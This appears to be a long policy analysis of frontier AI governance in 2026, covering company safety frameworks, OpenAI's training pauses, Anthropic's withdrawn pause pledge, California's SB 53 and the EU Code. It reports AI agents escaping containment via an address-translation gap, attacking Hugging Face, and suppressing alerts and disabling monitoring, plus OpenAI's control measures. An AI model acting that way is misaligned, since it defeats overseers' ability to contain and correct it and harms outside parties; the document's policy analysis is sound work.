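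The latest revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and a higher security standard, but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company. The same criticism applies, somewhat less strongly, to the other two.

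### How quickly a company can act

Anthropic published eight versions of its safety framework in the 32 months between September 2023 and May 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own since May 2024, about seven to nine months apart. By comparison, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took 41 months to produce their first AI standard.

Some of these revisions corrected rules that had worked badly. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment every three months, but the company found that this made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing, so in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. Another change in the same revision is harder to classify as a correction or a weakening. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic decided that the capability, at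 the level it had first chosen, did not justify them, and it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. That may well have been right, but Anthropic was judging a change that benefited it.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are better evidence of speed, because the company changed its practice as well as its written policy. It announced the first on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes that pause to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its framework committed it to pause once a model became Critical.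 To its credit, OpenAI paused before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. During training, an agent working on a research question found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send the question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and replaced the training run of the model involved with a new one.

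In November OpenAI wrote rules based on the lessons. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details.

- During research, models have no internet connection. OpenAI continually sets teams of its strongest models to look for a way out, and monitors everything its frontier models produce.
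- A central "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers who wrote the program built in a way to stop it.
- Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it.

These rules cover models that a company uses only internally, where the AI Act is weakest, and OpenAI wrote them within about four months of the July break-in. However, the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and in September the damaging delay came from a shutdown that should have been automatic. Outsiders will learn how well the new automatic shutdown works only if OpenAI reports the next failure honestly.

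Monitoring on this scale is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is covering the cost itself as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Helen Toner, a former board member, called the August pause a positive sign, but argued that a pause should last until the company meets a safety standard, not for a fixed number of weeks. The September pause came closer to this because OpenAI made restarting conditional on checking its fixes and running more adversarial tests, though it still set those conditions and decided when it had met them.

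The pauses don't prove that frameworks alone can stop a company. OpenAI was also dealing with a public break-in and departures from its safety teams. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort, but he told Axios that its own researchers were part of the reason to pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It would be a harder test if a company crossed a threshold without publicity, an accident or discontent among its staff.

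### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained the strongest promise any large developer had made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

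Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

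Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for models that could automate AI research, which Anthropic defines as models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and published reports on the results. It writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

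Anthropic still promises to delay a model of this kind in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that the model is safe. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

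In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review any report that covers models that could automate research and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report. Having to publish its reasoning may make a company behave better. But Anthropic can change the policy again with its board's approval, and it doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

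Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the policy was inadequate from the start because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harms that chatbots already cause.

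The criticism grew louder in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and says it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". The unusually broad list of signatories includes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of human extinction. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed.

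"Weakened" is accurate for the pause, but "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons and a list of changes. Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to the policy itself, which it said sets out when to slow down. Since February, the policy has done so only for the two situations described above.

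Anthropic's best defence is that a promise it would not keep is worse than none, because governments and the public might rely on it. This is a fair reason to change the policy before a crisis instead of during one, but also a strong reason not to leave such promises to companies.

### Why neither company pauses alone

Anthropic's reasoning describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters until penalties are added to the example.

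| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, because continuing gives it the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

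In this table, continuing is always worth 1 more than pausing, so any fine above 1 makes each company prefer to pause if the fine is sure to be imposed. If an inspector catches only a fraction p of violations, a fine of F deters them when p × F is greater than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 4, which is all that a company would gain by racing ahead alone. Customers can have the same effect if enough of them leave a company that refuses to pause.

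Verification also helps without any fine, provided that the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Each can promise to pause for as long as the other does. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a company values its payoff next month compared with this month. A company that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices after k months, and then both get 1 a month from then on. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

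δ^k ≥ 1/3

With δ at 0.8, the promise holds if the rival notices a breach within four months, but not if it takes five. Companies that can inspect each other quickly therefore need a regulator much less. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is conditional in this way, but it works only if Anthropic can see what they are doing.

The table predicts that no company ever pauses alone, yet OpenAI did so twice in two months. One reason is that an unsafe model also harms the company that builds it, through lawsuits, investigations and resignations, and the table leaves out that harm. Another is that OpenAI's pauses were short. A company loses little of its lead in two weeks, whereas Anthropic's old promise might have required it to stop for a year. OpenAI's pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, but they provide little evidence about long pauses.

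Real companies can also talk to each other, though this may be illegal. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that each company may slow down by itself but that antitrust law forbids the companies to agree to do so. If a court accepted this, the law would penalise the companies for choosing the outcome that both companies in the table prefer. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate such talks or at least enable them.

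The table also assumes that both companies see the danger the same way. A company that thinks the risk is small, or that is behind and hopes to catch up, may prefer a race to a joint pause, and neither inspections nor conversation will persuade it. With more than two companies, one such holdout can be enough to undo an agreement. Penalties still work on a holdout, but somebody with legal authority has to impose them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts this, and calls for companies to act jointly while governments change incentives and help with monitoring.

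The industry's existing forum for cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum, is much more modest. It collects its members' methods so that a company can copy what works elsewhere. One of its reports describes common ways to make models safer, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data or making a model unlearn it, along with their known limits. Sharing methods makes it easier to be careful, and it involves no agreement to slow down. But the report doesn't cover company security, risk governance or safety culture, and the containment failures at OpenAI in 2026 were largely failures of security.

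### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, based only on what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

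A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its most valuable files. The low scores for security therefore partly measure secrecy. High scores can also mislead. OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, internal and external penetration tests, and payments to people who report bugs in its own account of how it had met its commitments. Seventeen months later, its models broke out of its research environment. The list may have been accurate, but it could not show whether the measures would work.

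In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts give companies letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. Some of the evidence behind the grades concerns what companies say more than what they do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), one of the evidence sheets, records that Amodei warned Congress about biological weapons and that several of Anthropic's founders signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Such candour is useful to the public, but it is weak evidence that a company has the danger under control. The critics who signed the November statement complain of this gap between acknowledging danger and controlling it at Anthropic.

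People with access to a company can learn much more than public documents reveal. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether its models were safe. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it began letting four research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises and examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets terms for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These assessors could report whether the 35-second shutdown works, which no one can determine from public documents. But they work there at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI can end the arrangement.

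## State laws and codes that make company safety policies binding

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the main weakness of company safety policies, which is that a company can ignore them. Each law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and lets the state fine them for breaking their own rules or lying about them. Legislators don't have to know which tests a model should pass, and companies can change the tests as models improve. The EU reached a similar result with a voluntary code attached to the AI Act.

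### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and tell the truth about its risks. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

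Few models are certain to qualify. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, used public estimates of training compute and found only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is almost certainly higher, because developers rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models. California also has trouble telling which models qualify, and largely depends on companies to recognise that the law applies to them.

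A large developer has four main duties.

- It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models.
- By the day it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part.
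- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The third duty covers models that a company never releases, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to those. But all four duties concern only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

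Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about,
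- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the state concluded the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. This is an embarrassing gap in a law that lists loss of control among the dangers it addresses. The law's clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt, and it might cover an episode OpenAI disclosed in October, when agents working inside the company suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Even then, OpenAI is the first to judge whether its agents were deceptive and whether they made a catastrophe materially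 more likely.

A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

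SB 53's new protections against retaliation cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. "Illusion" is a little strong, because SB 53 preserves California's older whistleblower law for everyone else. Still, an engineer who notices a containment failure while working on something unrelated gets none of the new protections.

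The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under it. Even the smallest large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

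### The stricter bill that failed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was much more demanding than SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors as well as developers, and required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53.

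New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and the Illinois law, SB 315, follow SB 53 in most respects. The table lists the main differences.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Developers | Developers | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | As in SB 53 | Required |
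| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | As in SB 53 |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and found that the strictest American bills failed, while milder ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Bills also lost their strongest clauses before passage. New York's legislators removed a ban on deploying models whose risks were too high. SB 53's sponsors added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025, but the final text omitted it. As a result, no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from general release, as it did in April 2026.

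That pattern is based on only a few bills, and Illinois, which requires evaluations, does not fit it well. The politics have also changed since CSIS finished its analysis in June. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a law it had opposed.

In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for the state to set minimum standards itself, require independent testing from training through deployment, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Five months earlier, CSIS had described shutdown requirements as an idea that had lost support. Newsom now backs a stronger version of one of the most controversial provisions in the bill he vetoed, though the legislature has not yet acted on it.

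### Trust but verify

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that a disclosure law produces evidence while governments are still deciding what else to require. Under this approach, companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

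John Bailey makes a similar case in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This addresses half of the Collingridge dilemma well, since a government that receives reports from the beginning should know more by the time it has to decide. It does less about the other half, which is whether the government still has the power to act on what it learns. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the state block a release.

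California also still relies on companies' word much more than it checks what they do. Ziosi and colleagues list tasks that the state still has to finish: deciding which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be, sorting incident reports by urgency, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and building a supply of competent evaluators. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

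SB 53 gives the state no routine way to inspect a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that in his signing statement he had presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

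The public can read the frameworks and release reports, but a company may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so an investigator can ask for it. Incident reports and internal risk assessments go only to the state and are exempt from California's public records law.

Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Illinois will probably provide the first American evidence on whether such audits work, because its evaluators must report non-compliance and can face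 penalties. CSIS worries that those penalties will deter the independent researchers the system needs.

### Weakening a framework without breaking the law

A company can weaken its own framework and still comply with SB 53. The statute lists topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum for any of them. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer that had promised to have outsiders test every model for cyberattack skills could drop that promise on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The release report would have to describe how far outsiders took part, so a reader might notice the change sooner. The statute does not settle whether the old promise still binds the company during those 30 days.

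SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, and the law does not forbid such a change. The main restraint is that a company must publicly justify the change, and the attorney general can sue if the justification misleads people about catastrophic risk. Staff, customers and investors may also object. These pressures were not enough to make Anthropic keep its promise.

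The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises "two outside teams will test every model before release" breaks the law if it ever uses only one team, while a company that promises to "consider external input where appropriate" can hardly break it at all. Fines for broken promises therefore fall on the companies that made the clearest ones, unless the state also sets a minimum level of detail.

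A dispute about OpenAI shows how much depends on precise wording. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. The company committed in it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an analysis by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

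OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

If the facts are as Forlini reports them, the Midas Project has the better argument, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its published framework, and doing similar work under another policy is not compliance. California could collect at most $3 million for three violations. A more lasting worry is that companies will keep one policy for the regulator and another for their engineers, which would leave the law governing the less important one.

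### The EU's Code of Practice

Europe backs company safety policies with a minimum standard. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in about ten months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk, who promise to write, follow and update a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

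When a company signs the Code, the AI Office concentrates on whether the company follows it, and can count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office.

Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves mainly for harmonised standards. The Commission can still decide that a signatory's measures were too weak. The Code was ready in a quarter of the time that the first AI standard took, because no standards committee had to agree to it and the Commission did not have to cite it in the Official Journal.

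The Code is more specific than SB 53. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable experts. They must report an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on its severity. They must also divide responsibility for risk inside the company into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission considered this division unclear enough to publish a separate legal analysis with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

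The AI Act requires both signatories and non-signatories of the European Code to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies promise, so a signatory that weakens its framework too far breaks the Act. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act, but not simply for breaking the Code. Europe therefore has a minimum standard that California lacks, though the Act describes it so generally that the AI Office would have to argue about what it requires.

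### California's first case

The most important American enforcement action so far relies on older law. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. Bonta filed suit on 16 November.

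The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint describes hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

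*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides neither remedy when a company follows an unsafe practice or violates its own safety framework, which may be why Bonta sued under other statutes. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

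The case supports the view that existing law covers much of AI. Bonta went from a public incident to a lawsuit in just under four months without a rule written for frontier models. The case also shows how little a regulator can learn from an unwilling company. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted correspondence. OpenAI maintains that it has cooperated constructively. A judge can settle the dispute, but OpenAI will probably have released several more models by then.

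California has not yet published the number of incidents that companies have reported under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Because the reporting rules are so narrow, a low number could mean either that few incidents occurred or that most fell outside the rules. No court had imposed a fine under SB 53 by early December 2026.

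### Federal law that could replace state law

Congress could undo much of this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. SB 53 contains a clause providing that it would give way. The three state laws are so alike that a company complying with the strictest parts of each would satisfy all of them. This makes the usual argument for preemption, that companies should not have to follow fifty different rulebooks, fairly weak for frontier models currently.

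President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The order could not itself repeal those laws. Earlier that year, Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped the idea. Trump has since proposed a safety framework under which companies would regulate themselves. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* in October 2026 that companies had begun to adopt the framework, while the Federal Trade Commission appeared to be stepping up its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

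In June 2026 Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It borrows the main elements of the state laws, adds independent verification organisations like those Virginia and Connecticut have authorised, and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS sees the draft as a sign that the states' experiments are shaping national policy.

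During the three years that states would have to wait, frontier models' time horizons would grow about a thousandfold at the latest growth rate, or 35-fold at the older one. If the federal rules turned out to have a gap like the one in SB 53's incident definition, only Congress could close it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, a confidential text that Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The power to block a model would still go beyond SB 53, which lets the state fine a developer but not block its models. But before anyone outside the company had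 used the model, it would be very hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the provision displaced only laws written specifically for frontier models, it would remove SB 53 but leave California free to sue over unfair competition and public nuisance. If it covered any state law as applied to AI development, it could end those claims too.

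## Other ways a standard can take the place of a statute

The EU's presumption of conformity and the American disclosure laws both attach legal consequences to rules that legislators did not write. Regulators, courts, buyers and insurers can do the same in at least six other ways. Engineers and insurers relied on some of these for boilers and reactors long before AI.

An invented case helps to compare them. Suppose a published standard calls for AI developers to test each model's containment against 200 known escape methods. A developer runs every test, and its model passes. The model then escapes by a method that isn't on the list and destroys data at an outside company, which loses $2 billion. Two rival developers had already installed a cheap automatic cut-off that would have stopped the model, but the standard doesn't mention one.

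| Route | Who enforces the standard | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation by reference | A regulator | Fines or orders, even if nobody was hurt |
| Negligence law | Anyone who suffers harm, through a court | Compensation for the loss |
| Safe harbour | A court, when the company claims protection | The protection |
| Government purchasing | The agency that buys | The contract, and damages for a false claim of compliance |
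| Insurance | The insurer | A higher premium or an unpaid claim |
| Licensed private verifier | The verifier and the agency that licenses it | Whatever the licensing statute sets |

### Incorporation by reference

A regulation can require companies to follow a published standard, which gives the standard the force of law. In the invented case, the regulator would have no grounds for a fine, because the developer ran all 200 tests. If the developer had skipped one, the regulator could have fined it before anything went wrong, but the company that lost its data would get nothing in either case.

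Standards incorporated this way go out of date. US federal regulations normally name one edition, and an agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. The federal workplace rules on flammable liquids are still based largely on a fire-safety standard from 1969.

China has moved quickly to add numerical thresholds to its AI rules. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how a Chinese standards body turned the 2023 measures on generative AI into specific tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. An inspector can easily check these refusal rates, but they only measure what a chatbot will discuss and don't show whether an agent can break out of a test environment.

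The US has no equivalent for frontier models. The best-known American document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. State lawmakers use it as a baseline for their own rules, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Negligence and industry custom

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Following a published standard is evidence of care, and ignoring one is evidence of carelessness, but neither usually settles the case.

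The classic ruling is Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no reliable radio receivers and missed the storm warnings. Petersen's *The T.J. Hooper* recounts that four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and anchored safely. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, so the owner could point out that it had followed common practice.

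Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Later judges still rely on the passage, as the citations in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* show.

Like the radio, the automatic cut-off in the invented case is cheap, available and already used by some competitors. A court could make the developer pay the full $2 billion even though it passed every test in the standard. Negligence law can require a new safeguard sooner than any standards committee can, because nobody has to write a rule about it first.

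Courts can be slow to announce what reasonable care requires, though. Hand ruled 52 months after the storm, and at the latest growth rate the time horizons of frontier models would double 14 times in that period. Many lawsuits never produce a ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, and other developers can't learn the standard of care from a settlement. A House Democrat has since proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

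### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a company that follows a named standard gets full or partial protection from liability. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Texas's AI law offers a narrower defence to a company that substantially complies with NIST's latest guidance on generative AI and discovers its own violation through an internal review.

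*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that frontier developers voluntarily meet a higher standard of care, set by private bodies, in exchange for legal protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. California's SB 813 began with a similar idea. The law firm Pillsbury noted in April 2025 that certification under the original bill might give a developer a clear defence in court. The bill stalled that year, and its main backer, the nonprofit Fathom, planned to change the bill's legal protection, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported.

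The version that became law in September 2026, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), offers much less. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which is close to what a court would probably have decided anyway.

A full safe harbour would reverse *The T. J. Hooper*. The developer in the invented case would owe nothing, the outside company would bear the whole $2 billion, and no developer would have a legal reason to install a cut-off until the standard mentioned one. A full safe harbour may be justified where standards are good and few companies follow them, but it is a poor fit for frontier AI because the standards barely exist and would need frequent revision.

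### Government purchasing

A government can require its suppliers to meet a standard. The FedRAMP programme already requires cloud companies that want to hold US federal data to meet security controls from a NIST catalogue. A supplier that breaks such a requirement can lose its contract. If it lied about complying, the False Claims Act allows the US government to recover three times its losses, and a whistleblower who exposed the lie can receive a share of the money.

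In the hypothetical case, the agency would have no claim because the developer kept its promise. But the agency could require a cut-off in its next contract without waiting for a legislature or a standards body. Purchasing is therefore, in theory, one of the quickest ways to impose a new requirement.

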